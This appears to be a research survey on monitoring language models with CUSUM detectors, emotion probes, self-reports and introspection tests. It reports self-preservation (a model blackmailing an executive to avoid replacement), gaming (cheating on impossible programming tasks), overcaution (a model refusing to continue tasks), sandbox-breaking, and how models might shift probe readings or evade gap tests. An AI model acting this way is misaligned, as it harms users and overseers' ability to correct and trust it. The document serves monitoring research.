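Itkin tested CUSUM on the RAGTruth collection, where human annotators had marked made-up passages in 943 of 2,700 generated texts. The detectors used 33 features per token, including text statistics and the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its words. Itkin set their thresholds to give one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens on average.

A linear classifier that scored each token separately raised the alarm an average of 30.8 tokens after a made-up passage began. A better, nonlinear classifier cut this delay by about 13 tokens, to 17.9, and accumulating its scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5, to 13.4. These averages cover only the passages that the detectors caught, and none of the main detectors caught more than 40% of the passages at this false-alarm rate. Made-up passages last only about 11 tokens on average, so many alarms probably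 came after the passage had ended.

The scores in this experiment were far from independent. Neighbouring scores from the recurrent network that Itkin used as a detector had a correlation of 0.94. If the scores had been independent, raising the threshold by 1 would have cut the false alarm rate by a factor of about 2.6. It actually cut the rate by a factor of only about 1.05, because a single long run of high scores could push G above almost any threshold. Scores from successive turns can also form such runs, for instance when a user stays on one subject.

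### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to a model's activations to defend against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user works towards a harmful request over several messages. After each user message and before the reply, the system reads the activations at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. It scores them along five directions associated with refusal and adds 64 learned features. A small network converts these into a risk score r between 0 and 1.

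CUSUM uses the log-odds of this score, ln(r/(1−r)), as its evidence. The log-odds is 0 for a risk of 0.5 and 2.2 for a risk of 0.9. The baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations.

When G is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns of the conversation eight times with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If G ends up much higher after the attack messages, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

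Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the model's first harmful reply the alarm came. They counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it. On three benchmarks, SafeDream detected 89% to 92% of attacks, with an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns. It also raised an alarm in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm after the first harmful reply on average, but they ran at their default settings, while SafeDream had trained on conversations from the same benchmarks.

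The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the detector could not identify an attack by topic alone. But GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and the attacks came from elsewhere, so differences in writing style may have helped the detector tell them apart.

On the main benchmark, the false alarm rate was 7.9% with CUSUM and 13.8% without it, but CUSUM also reduced the lead from 1.49 to 1.11 turns and the share of attacks detected from 94% to 89%. The simulations contributed more to the early warning, since removing them cut the lead to 0.53 turns.

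The lead also depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. When a flag from one classifier was enough, the alarm came on average 1.53 turns too late, in conversations of only about five turns. Under this definition SafeDream still did better than the other methods, but the claim that it warns before the model complies depends on accepting the two-out-of-three rule.

The baseline also has no margin above the harmless average, so G doesn't tend to fall in a harmless conversation, and noise alone will eventually push it to the threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 4, removing the margin would cut the average time to a false alarm from 335 turns to 27. This hardly matters over five turns, but it could make the alarm unusable in a long agent session.

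### Behavioural signals over 100 turns

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested alarms in much longer dialogues and found that they transferred poorly between models. In each of 100 turns, the model had to update a record, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question about it. A program computed the correct answers. The difficulty of the questions changed on a schedule in 18 of each model's 30 dialogues and stayed the same in the other 12, the stationary ones.

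All of the signals came from the model's behaviour, not its activations. The main ones were accuracy and coherence. Coherence is high when neighbouring steps of the written reasoning rarely contradict each other. An accuracy alarm is useful only in experiments, because a deployed monitor has no correct answers to check against.

When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about twenty turns, even in stationary dialogues, which left no normal period to use as a baseline. Coherence was little help either, since a model that has the stock figures wrong can still reason consistently from them. In GPT-4o-mini, coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, and repeated answers to the same question became more alike.

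Şenol therefore tested the alarms in dialogues where the program replaced the history with a correct summary at every turn. This prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. Şenol applied the rules developed on GPT-4o-mini to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B without modifying them. CUSUM on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma.

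For Llama, a threshold rule on coherence fired in 11 of the 18 changing dialogues (61%) and 6 of the 12 stationary ones (50%), so its alarms were almost uninformative. For Gemma, it fired in 16 of the changing dialogues (89%) and 3 of the stationary ones (25%). These alarms were informative, but the false-alarm rate was far above the 5% target.

The monitor missed some of the changes because of its design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't fire before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later reran CUSUM on the unaveraged readings, measured against each dialogue's first 30 turns, with thresholds again set on GPT-4o-mini. This caught changes in accuracy in 13 of 18 dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. Sensitivity transferred well to the other models, but false alarms in stationary dialogues rose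 from none in 12 for GPT-4o-mini to 3 in 12 for Llama. The coherence version had few false alarms but caught only 5 changes for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama and 8 for Gemma.

A single right or wrong answer also carries little information. In Şenol's simulations, a detector monitoring one dialogue detected the change 80% of the time only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5, while the scheduled changes were 0.1 to 0.3. Pooling six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, but a pooled alarm can't identify which session has changed. A graded probe score might carry more information per turn, but Şenol's experiments didn't include one.

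### Why a threshold may fail on another model

The same threshold can be strict for one model and lax for another, because its effect depends on the normal level and noise of the readings. The SAS figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. A threshold of 4 that gives a false alarm every 335 turns for one model would give one every 77 turns for a model whose normal score is 0.25 SD higher, and every 27 turns if the score is 0.5 SD higher. With a threshold of 5, doubling the standard deviation of the readings shortens the time between false alarms from 931 turns to 27.

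The same internal change may also move the second model's score less. If it moves the score by 0.5 SD instead of 1, a threshold of 5 takes 38 turns to reach instead of 10. Probes have to be refitted for each model because the directions differ. For SafeDream, this means refitting both the layer and the directions, and Yan and colleagues tested only one model.

Taking the baseline from the start of each session, as Şenol's rerun did, only approximately corrects for differences in the normal level. With 30 independent turns, the estimated average is typically off by 0.18 SD, and with ten turns by 0.32 SD, enough to change the false-alarm rate severalfold. The opening turns may also be unusual. In *Don't Ask*, impulsivity scores rose by 0.64 SD between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.14 SD between turns 2 and 10. An alarm that took its baseline from the first turn would count an ordinary conversation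 as a change.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a partial remedy that compares each score with reference scores from the same position in other texts. This accounts for the usual drift, but consecutive scores remain dependent, so the mathematical guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that the false-alarm rate of a related detector has to be measured.

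Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more data than Şenol had. Zero alarms in 12 stationary dialogues are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, by a formula Şenol gives. If the threshold was just high enough to avoid any alarm in the 12 GPT-4o-mini dialogues, 12 Llama dialogues would have an 11% chance of producing three or more alarms even if the two models behaved identically. Llama's three alarms are therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models. By the same formula, an operator would need 59 ordinary sessions without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and another 59 for each new model.

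## Emotion probes and self-ratings in Anthropic's welfare assessments

Most of the experiments so far used small or openly available models. Anthropic collects probe scores and self-reports from its own largest models and publishes the results in system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. These measurements are part of its model welfare research, so they concern moods more than intentions.

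### Emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April 2026, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who feel each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and derived a direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

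A vector made from stories about fear might respond only to frightened vocabulary. To test this, the researchers used sets of prompts that differed only in one number. In one set, a user has taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score just before the reply went up and the "calm" score went down. Vocabulary can't explain these changes, because only the dose differed.

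Steering showed that the vectors affect behaviour. In one test, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model give up its leverage by revealing the affair to the whole company.

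The programming tests also provide the study's best argument for reading activations as well as text. Reducing "calm" made the model cheat more and fill its reasoning with capitalised outbursts. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a monitor that reads only text can miss the change in the model's internal state.

Anthropic calls the emotion vectors "local" because they represent the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text and do not persistently track Claude's state. That emotion can be someone else's. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector first rose while the model read other people's desperate emails, and rose again when it considered its own situation. If Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's when the story ends.

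Smoothing the readings can attribute a character's emotion to the assistant. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax return, then for a scene in which a widow clears out a wardrobe, and then for more help with the tax return. An average over the three turns would show raised sadness, although the assistant may have been no sadder at any point. A Kalman filter has to treat the middle reading as noise or as a change in the assistant's state, when it may be an accurate reading of the widow's sadness.

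But a steered state can have a lasting effect. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يتسبب التعامل مع الذكاء الاصطناعي ككيان واعٍ في تفاقم خطورته؟* describes an experiment by Cameron Berg, who founded a non-profit that studies possible AI consciousness, and a colleague. They steered models towards pleasant or unpleasant states while the models read descriptions of two arbitrary environments. When asked later, the models tended to prefer the one they had read about in the pleasant state, even when the text was identical. The steering presumably altered the cached activations, whereas an ordinary mood persists only through the text.

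### Interviews and ratings

The same kind of probe appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026. The card also reports interviews in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its circumstances, such as its lack of long-term memory. Opus 4.6 held about 50 interviews on each aspect, with varied styles and personas. After each interview, Mythos Preview stated its overall view, suggested an improvement, and rated its sentiment and its uncertainty on 7-point scales.

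The model rated its sentiment as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%. If each step on the scale counts as one point, the average is about a tenth of a point below neutral. The model almost never used the rest of the scale, so the ratings may miss small differences between topics. It was consistently negative about abusive users and about having no say in its training.

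Anthropic used a language model to judge how consistent Mythos Preview's answers were across interviews on the same topic. The average score was above 8, where 8 means "highly consistent". Leading questions swayed the model somewhat, but less than early Opus models. Anthropic cites this robustness as one reason for slightly more confidence in the reports. It is weak evidence, because a model that had learned a stock answer would also be consistent.

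Anthropic has fairly direct evidence that training shapes what the model writes about itself. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, to trace the model's frequent statements of uncertainty about its own experience. The method often retrieved training data about the Claude character's uncertainty over consciousness. Self-rated sentiment also jumped between model generations when Anthropic made Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, a large part of training. Other parts of character training changed at the same time, and Anthropic does not claim to have shown the cause.

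In 83% of interviews, Mythos Preview itself raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. When the interviewer asked why, 96% of its explanations mentioned Anthropic's interest in shaping the reports, and 57% mentioned that training might produce answers independent of its internal states. These doubts are reasonable, but they are self-reports too and may also come from training.

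Researchers can check a model's reports about its preferences against its behaviour. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, found that Mythos Preview described its preferences consistently, but that these descriptions only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. It tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks without choosing them over concrete and simple ones. This finding fits poorly with Anthropic's summary that the model's self-reports "tend to correlate well" with its behaviour.

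### What the probes measured

For the probe tests, Anthropic wrote 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?", and read the activations at the last token before the reply. The model had already processed the question by then, so the readings measure its reaction to being asked about its circumstances, which may not resemble its state at other times. Martorell instead scored the conversation before adding the rating question.

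Anthropic subtracted the average score on simple factual questions and grouped the emotions into six clusters. Most earlier models had about the same sadness score on questions about their own circumstances as on messages in which a user expresses mild distress. Mythos Preview's sadness score was 0.014 on questions about itself and 0.043 with a distressed user. Its joy score was about the same on demanding tasks as on questions about itself, whereas other models scored higher on the tasks. Anthropic concludes from the joy scores that Mythos Preview represents its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models do, and not just that it reacts more strongly to users' distress.

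Rephrasing some of the questions positively halved the sadness score, from 0.014 to 0.007. Anthropic calls this change minor, and it is small compared with the gap between the two kinds of prompt. But because the score halved, the absolute level of sadness measured for questions about the model itself depends a good deal on their wording.

Anthropic also compared the probes with a language model's scores of the emotions expressed in the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), so even the valence probe accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the text scores. This comparison didn't include the model's own ratings. Self-rated sentiment from the interviews correlated strongly with a language model's scores of the interview text, but that comparison is between two readings of the same text and doesn't use the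 model's activations.

When the probe and the text rating disagreed, the model had often described an emotion without expressing it. In one reply, it described "something that functions like resistance" and said this was not quite distress. The probe for depression-related concepts was two standard deviations above its mean, but the language model rating the text gave the reply only 1.2 out of 10 for the emotion. The model may have been in a negative state that was stronger than its wording suggested, or the probe may have responded to the subject of the sentence. Anthropic favours neither reading. In a similar case, it notes that features related to hiding emotions may only reflect words about hiding them.

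The card also compares probe scores with preferences between tasks. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, pleasant emotions had strongly predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred. In a larger comparison of 3,600 tasks across four models, the correlation between preference and valence, or pleasantness, ranged from −0.14 to +0.22, while the correlation between preference and arousal, or emotional intensity, ranged only from +0.35 to +0.43. The emotions most correlated with preference included "alarmed" and "enraged" as well as "ecstatic". So the probes seem to pick up something like engagement with preferred tasks rather than happiness.

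### How the questioner changes the answer

In another test, models chose between having Anthropic change their circumstances and helping a user in a minor way, such as saving them a few hours of work. Mythos Preview had suggested the changes in its interviews; one example was giving the model a say in its own training. The table shows how often three models chose the change.

| Model | Neutral question | Question from "the Anthropic model welfare team" | Question with a note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
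| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

Anthropic gives the second figure for Mythos Preview as 83% in one passage and 91% in another. The table uses 83%, which puts Mythos Preview's results in the same order as those of the other two models.

Naming the welfare team moved the answers by 24 percentage points, while ordinary rewording had much less effect. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different phrasings and orders of the options, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. An analyst who measured only this scatter would miss the bias from naming the team and overestimate how reliable the answers are. We can't tell whether the answers are closer to the truth with the team named or without it, because the model may exaggerate its wishes for a sympathetic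 questioner or play them down without one.

The questioner can affect probe scores too. According to commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team raised the scores for joy and tranquillity and lowered those for sadness and fear. Perhaps the model's state becomes more positive when it recognises a welfare interview. But the probes are local, so they may only be registering the greeting's friendly tone. A greeting in the same tone from an unrelated team would help distinguish these explanations.

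Background information also changes self-reports. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) at 41%. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after it received a draft of the system card and extensive internal documentation. The documents may have corrected false assumptions, but thezvi suspects they led the model towards a particular answer.

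A later review by thezvi, *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, warns that the character a model shows Anthropic's staff in an obvious welfare assessment may be one of several. That possibility may become harder to rule out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

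### Affect in training and deployment

Monitoring ordinary use partly avoids the interviewer effect, because nobody asks the model about its feelings. In Anthropic's assessment, language models classified Mythos Preview's apparent affect in transcripts from training and deployment. Apparent affect means any behaviour that would suggest an emotion in a person.

Anthropic found negative affect in 3.6% of training environments, mostly after the model repeatedly failed at a task or when its reasoning looped. In deployment, the figure was 1% to 2% of cases, almost always when the model was failing at a task and often when a user was also criticising it. Strongly negative affect appeared in at most 0.01% of cases.

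Several users reported that Mythos Preview gave up on a task as too difficult and kept refusing to continue, but the affect monitors flagged none of these cases. Because the monitors process only text, they would probably also miss desperation like that in the steering experiments, where the writing stayed composed.

Anthropic also ran simulated conversations, about 30 for each type of difficult user. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to become more distressed from turn to turn when a user kept criticising them, while Mythos Preview and other recent models did not. Few other results in the assessment concern change across turns. In the older models, earlier expressions of distress apparently made stronger ones more likely later, so tracking the trend would be more useful for monitoring those models.

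### Readings along a transcript

The welfare assessment of Mythos Preview does not estimate the model's state over a session. The interviews end with one set of ratings, the probe results are averages over separate prompts, and the affect monitors classify transcripts. In *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi writes that the assessment of Mythos 5 followed similar procedures.

Anthropic came closest to tracking in two plots that follow emotion vectors through single transcripts. In one transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" score, averaged over 500 tokens, rose through the failed attempts, fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores had also risen by the end, although the final proof was wrong.

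In the other transcript, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around this. The "frustrated" probe peaked during the first dozen or so failures, "desperate" rose slowly, and "sorry" rose while the model drafted and redrafted an apology. Anthropic averaged these readings over 2,000 tokens, which reduces independent noise as much as an exponential moving average with α = 0.001, compared with α = 0.004 for the 500-token average. If the averages cover only past tokens, a sudden change would take 2,000 tokens to show fully.

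Such heavy smoothing suits a slow build-up, and the plots are plausible evidence that the readings can follow one. But the plots don't show whether the readings reflect the model's state or just the text. For example, while the "desperate" reading was rising, the model was writing comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. The plots also include no measure of uncertainty and cover only selected transcripts.

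Scores averaged over 40 cases of "answer thrashing" are somewhat stronger evidence of persistence. In these very rare cases, the model repeatedly tries to write one word but produces another. Scores for emotions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the model kept failing, and returned to normal when it recovered. That pattern fits a hidden Markov model, but the text during these episodes also expresses a lot of anger and distress, which might explain the high scores.

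### Training pressure on the readings

The overall results changed little in later models. Thezvi notes that Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "broadly psychologically settled", the same phrase it had used for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports welfare broadly similar to that of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, with a mildly positive view of the model's circumstances. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found "few surprises" in the assessment of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

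Such stable results may mean that the models are stable, or that Anthropic has become good at training models to give settled answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, by thezvi, warns that a developer who relies on self-reports and emotion probes could end up optimising these measures instead of the welfare they are supposed to indicate.

How serious this is depends on how the developer uses the measures. Suppose it compares ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best wellbeing score. If the true states and the measurement errors are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 2.2 points above average, but its true state will be only about 1.1 points above average. Selection therefore improves the state, but by half as much as the score. Training on the score can be worse, because a model that learns to describe every situation calmly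 will score higher even if its state hasn't changed.

Training can also change probe readings. In Sonnet 4.5, the training that followed initial text prediction increased the activation of vectors such as "broody" and "reflective" and decreased that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Anthropic doesn't describe this as an attempt to improve the readings.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objects in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that the constitution in effect trains Claude that it may be conscious. Anthropic's influence-function results partly support this, since they link the model's expressions of uncertainty to such training data. Suleyman also claims that AI systems are "internally hollow". If that means they have no internal states that affect behaviour, steering experiments contradict it, though they don't show whether the systems feel anything. The neuroscientist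 Anil Seth, quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, finds it unsurprising that models trained on human writing contain emotion vectors, and thinks they could have them without any emotional experience.

Anthropic accepts much of the critics' case. In the Mythos Preview card, it warns that self-reports may reproduce training text or "perform the affect that training rewarded", and calls their reliability highly uncertain. It treats agreement between probes and self-reports as only modest evidence that both track something real. It also cites less formulaic answers as a hopeful sign, although a model can learn to vary its wording without learning to report its state. Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its replies about its circumstances with the same few words, whereas no repeated five-word phrase appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's replies.

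Developers can better answer the critics by using the readings to find problems in the model's surroundings. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find badly framed training tasks, then repaired them. Repairing a task removes a cause of the negative reading, which may remain if the model is just rewarded for sounding calm. Anthropic warns in its emotion-concepts study that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask its internal representations.

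A developer that trains on some of these measures could keep others out of training and selection as a check. Steering experiments linked the "desperate" score to cheating after repeated failures, so if the score fell because the state had changed, the model should also cheat less in that situation. If the cheating didn't fall, training probably changed the score more than the state.

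## When the model can change its own readings

Training can shift a reading without changing the state behind it, and so can the model's own output within a session. A model that tends to give agreeable answers may rate itself happier than its activations suggest, even if it doesn't intend to mislead. Part of the reading then comes from how the model answers, not from the state the analyst wants to measure.

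### Why one signal is not enough

Suppose the model adds a constant to every rating:

rating(t) = state(t) + offset + noise.

If nine ratings average 7, the state may be 7 with no offset, 4 with an offset of 3, or 9 with an offset of −2. All three cases produce ratings with the same statistics, so we can't tell them apart from the ratings alone, however many we collect. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

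A changing offset is no easier to find. If the state and the offset each follow a random walk with step variance 1, their sum is a random walk with step variance 2. An analyst would estimate Q = 2 and find that the filter fits the ratings well, even though half the movement comes from the offset.

There is evidence that models' answers contain such offsets. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality survey from five of its questions more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 received more questions in one prompt, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scales. When every question was worded so that agreeing meant having more of the trait, the average shift was still 0.76 points, or 1.15 standard deviations of human scores.

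Psychologists ask people to answer a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, to estimate how far people can distort their answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) applied this method to nine language models. The models played 50 invented people whose personality profiles the researchers had fixed in advance. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers consistently differed greatly between the two instructions.

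The contrast shows how far instructions move the answers. It doesn't reveal an offset already present in the "honest" answers, because that offset appears in both conditions and cancels. Comparing the estimated scores with the known profiles doesn't reveal it either, because the researchers used correlation, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

### The gap between two signals

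A second signal can expose the offset if the model has no influence over it. Take the probe from the earlier example, with a noise variance of 3 compared with the rating's 6, and suppose that the analyst has converted its scores to rating points. Then

rating − probe = offset + rating noise − probe noise.

The state cancels out of the gap between the two readings, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the state changes. If the errors are independent, the gap has a variance of 6 + 3 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. Its average over n turns has a standard error of 3/√n. An offset of 3 points is therefore two standard errors from zero after 4 turns and three after 9.

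With a threshold of two standard errors, the test would detect this offset only half the time after 4 turns, because noise is as likely to push the average below the threshold as above it. After 9 turns, it would detect the offset about 84% of the time. Smaller offsets take much longer to detect. For example, an offset of 1 point needs 81 turns to reach three standard errors. An analyst who wants to check after every turn can use a CUSUM on the gaps, because repeating the simple test would produce many more false alarms.

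The probe's scores are hard to convert to rating points. If the analyst finds the probe's zero by comparing its scores with the model's own ratings, the conversion removes the offset and the gap averages zero by construction. The test can then show only whether the offset has changed since that comparison. The test is also less precise. With nine turns before and nine after, the standard error is 1.4 instead of 1, so a change of 3 points is about two standard errors from zero.

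The test misses an error that shifts the rating and the probe score equally. If a gloomy subject lowers both by 3 points, the gap stays at zero. If errors in the gap persist from turn to turn, the test also underestimates the uncertainty in the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors at any two turns, the average gap over nine turns has a standard error of 2.2, so an offset of 3 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

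A drifting probe can look like a constant offset in the ratings. If the probe is right at the first turn and then loses 0.75 points per turn, its average error over nine turns is −3, which creates the same average gap as ratings that are 3 points too high. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) placed the same sentence in a model's replies turn after turn, and safety probes' scores on that sentence still drifted by tens of points out of 100. Plotting the gap over time may help, because drift produces a slope and a constant offset doesn't. But a slope can also come from a growing offset, or from ratings and probes that measure different states, which is the interpretation *Don't Ask* favoured for its own data.

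The test fails completely if the model can move both signals together. Adding 3 points to both the rating and the probe score creates no gap between them, and combining them would make the analyst more confident in the wrong value. How likely this is depends on how much access models have to their own activations and how well they can control them.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report something that an experimenter has put into their activations. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", Lindsey derived a direction from the activations the word produced. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

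An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before naming the word, because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought.

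That false-alarm result offers only limited reassurance for monitoring. Zero errors in 100 trials are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and if the unusual state is rare, false reports at that rate could easily outnumber real ones.

The question also primed the model, because it included an explanation that the experimenters might inject thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

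Open models show a similar ability, and how often they report an injection depends heavily on their training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected one. The assistant version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. The researchers suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. Detection then rose to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%.

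So the same injected concept can produce a denial or a report, depending on how readily the model makes such claims. In a yes-or-no report, this readiness acts as the offset. Asking again may not help much, because the model misses some concepts more often than others. About half of the 500 concepts had detection rates below 32%, and a model that rarely detects a concept will probably miss it again.

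Other researchers question what the successful reports are about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment in open models and found the results highly sensitive to the prompt, although some evidence of detection remained after its controls. The models detected that something was wrong more reliably than they identified what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether even this amounts to self-knowledge, since a model might respond to an irregularity and report it without representing its own state. Either mechanism could support an alarm for unusual states, but not a rating of a particular state that an analyst could put into a filter.

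Lindsey also found that an injection can change a model's account of its own intentions. The experimenter wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it afterwards, the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The same injection after the reply had no such effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activations, as introspection should. But this also means that a change in the activations can change the report to match, and the gap test would miss that.

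### Raising and lowering a concept on request

A model that can detect a state may not be able to control it. To test control, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations during the copying aligned with the word's direction. The results are average strengths, not success rates. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it above the normal level when told not to.

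Both instructions contain the word, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference. The instruction evidently matters, because sentences that contained the word but no instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation, produced a much smaller difference or none.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that all 25 open-weight models tested could raise the activation of a named concept on request or return it to its usual level. Suppression may be less complete than this result suggests. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), an instruction to suppress a concept made it easier for a probe to recover at the last token than when the prompt didn't mention it.

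A user who writes "stay calm while you do this" could therefore change a calmness probe's reading without any bad intent. To find out whether the model's state has changed too, an analyst would have to look at its behaviour, such as how often it cheats on impossible programming tasks.

### Neurofeedback

In these experiments, the prompt names the concept. A stricter test would have the model learn by itself how to change a score. Neuroscientists do this with people in neurofeedback training. A participant sees a circle whose size depends on a pattern of brain activity and tries to make the circle larger without knowing what the pattern is.

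Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama and Qwen models. They labelled sentences about moral and immoral acts 0 or 1, according to where the model's activations for each sentence lay along a chosen direction. After seeing up to 256 labelled sentences, the model had to produce activations that matched a given label. When it could write its own sentence, its activations shifted toward the requested label. The effect was largest for a direction that separated moral from immoral acts and smaller for directions without an obvious meaning.

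A model can shift its activations by choosing suitable words, so in a harder version the researchers filled in the model's reply with a randomly chosen sentence. The model could still shift its activations, but much less, and hardly at all in the early layers.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objects that the examples reveal the target. Anyone who sees a kind sentence labelled 1 and a cruel one labelled 0 can guess what the labels mean and write another kind sentence, with no access to activations. Replacing the model's reply with text supplied by the researchers doesn't fully remove the problem, because the model may already have been preparing a kind sentence, and its activations could reflect that plan.

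In their redesign, published in September 2026, the model saw no examples. It had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received only a number from 0 to 100, which it was told to make as high as possible. In some sessions the number rose with the output of a probe, such as one for positive sentiment. In others the number fell as the probe's output rose, and in a third group it was random. After each turn, the researchers also asked the model, outside the feedback loop, whether the sentence was positive or negative.

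Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four models, three subjects, five layers, and the two measures. In 45 of them, the final reading was significantly higher when the score rewarded a higher probe output than when it rewarded a lower one. Chance would produce fewer, since the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. But all the effects were small, below half a standard deviation for the probes, and they were spread unevenly across subjects, with 24 of the 45 for sentiment and 8 for truthfulness. The researchers conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

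Some of the significant results may not reflect control. In the sentiment sessions, the probe output tended to rise whatever the feedback, so the model saw its score go up on the normal scale and down on the reversed one. In a game about scores, a rising score is good news, which might raise the sentiment probe's output even on a neutral sentence. That could help explain why sentiment produced the most significant results.

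Both the probe output and the share of "positive" answers increased over the session, even when the scores were random. An analyst comparing the two signals could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation of a real change, and the gap between them would give little reason for doubt.

In October 2026, Baldelli and colleagues reported that three of ten models had small but consistent control over their activations on a fixed sentence, with an effect of at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning is a greater concern than feedback during a session, because it can make probes unreliable.

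### When the model sees its readings

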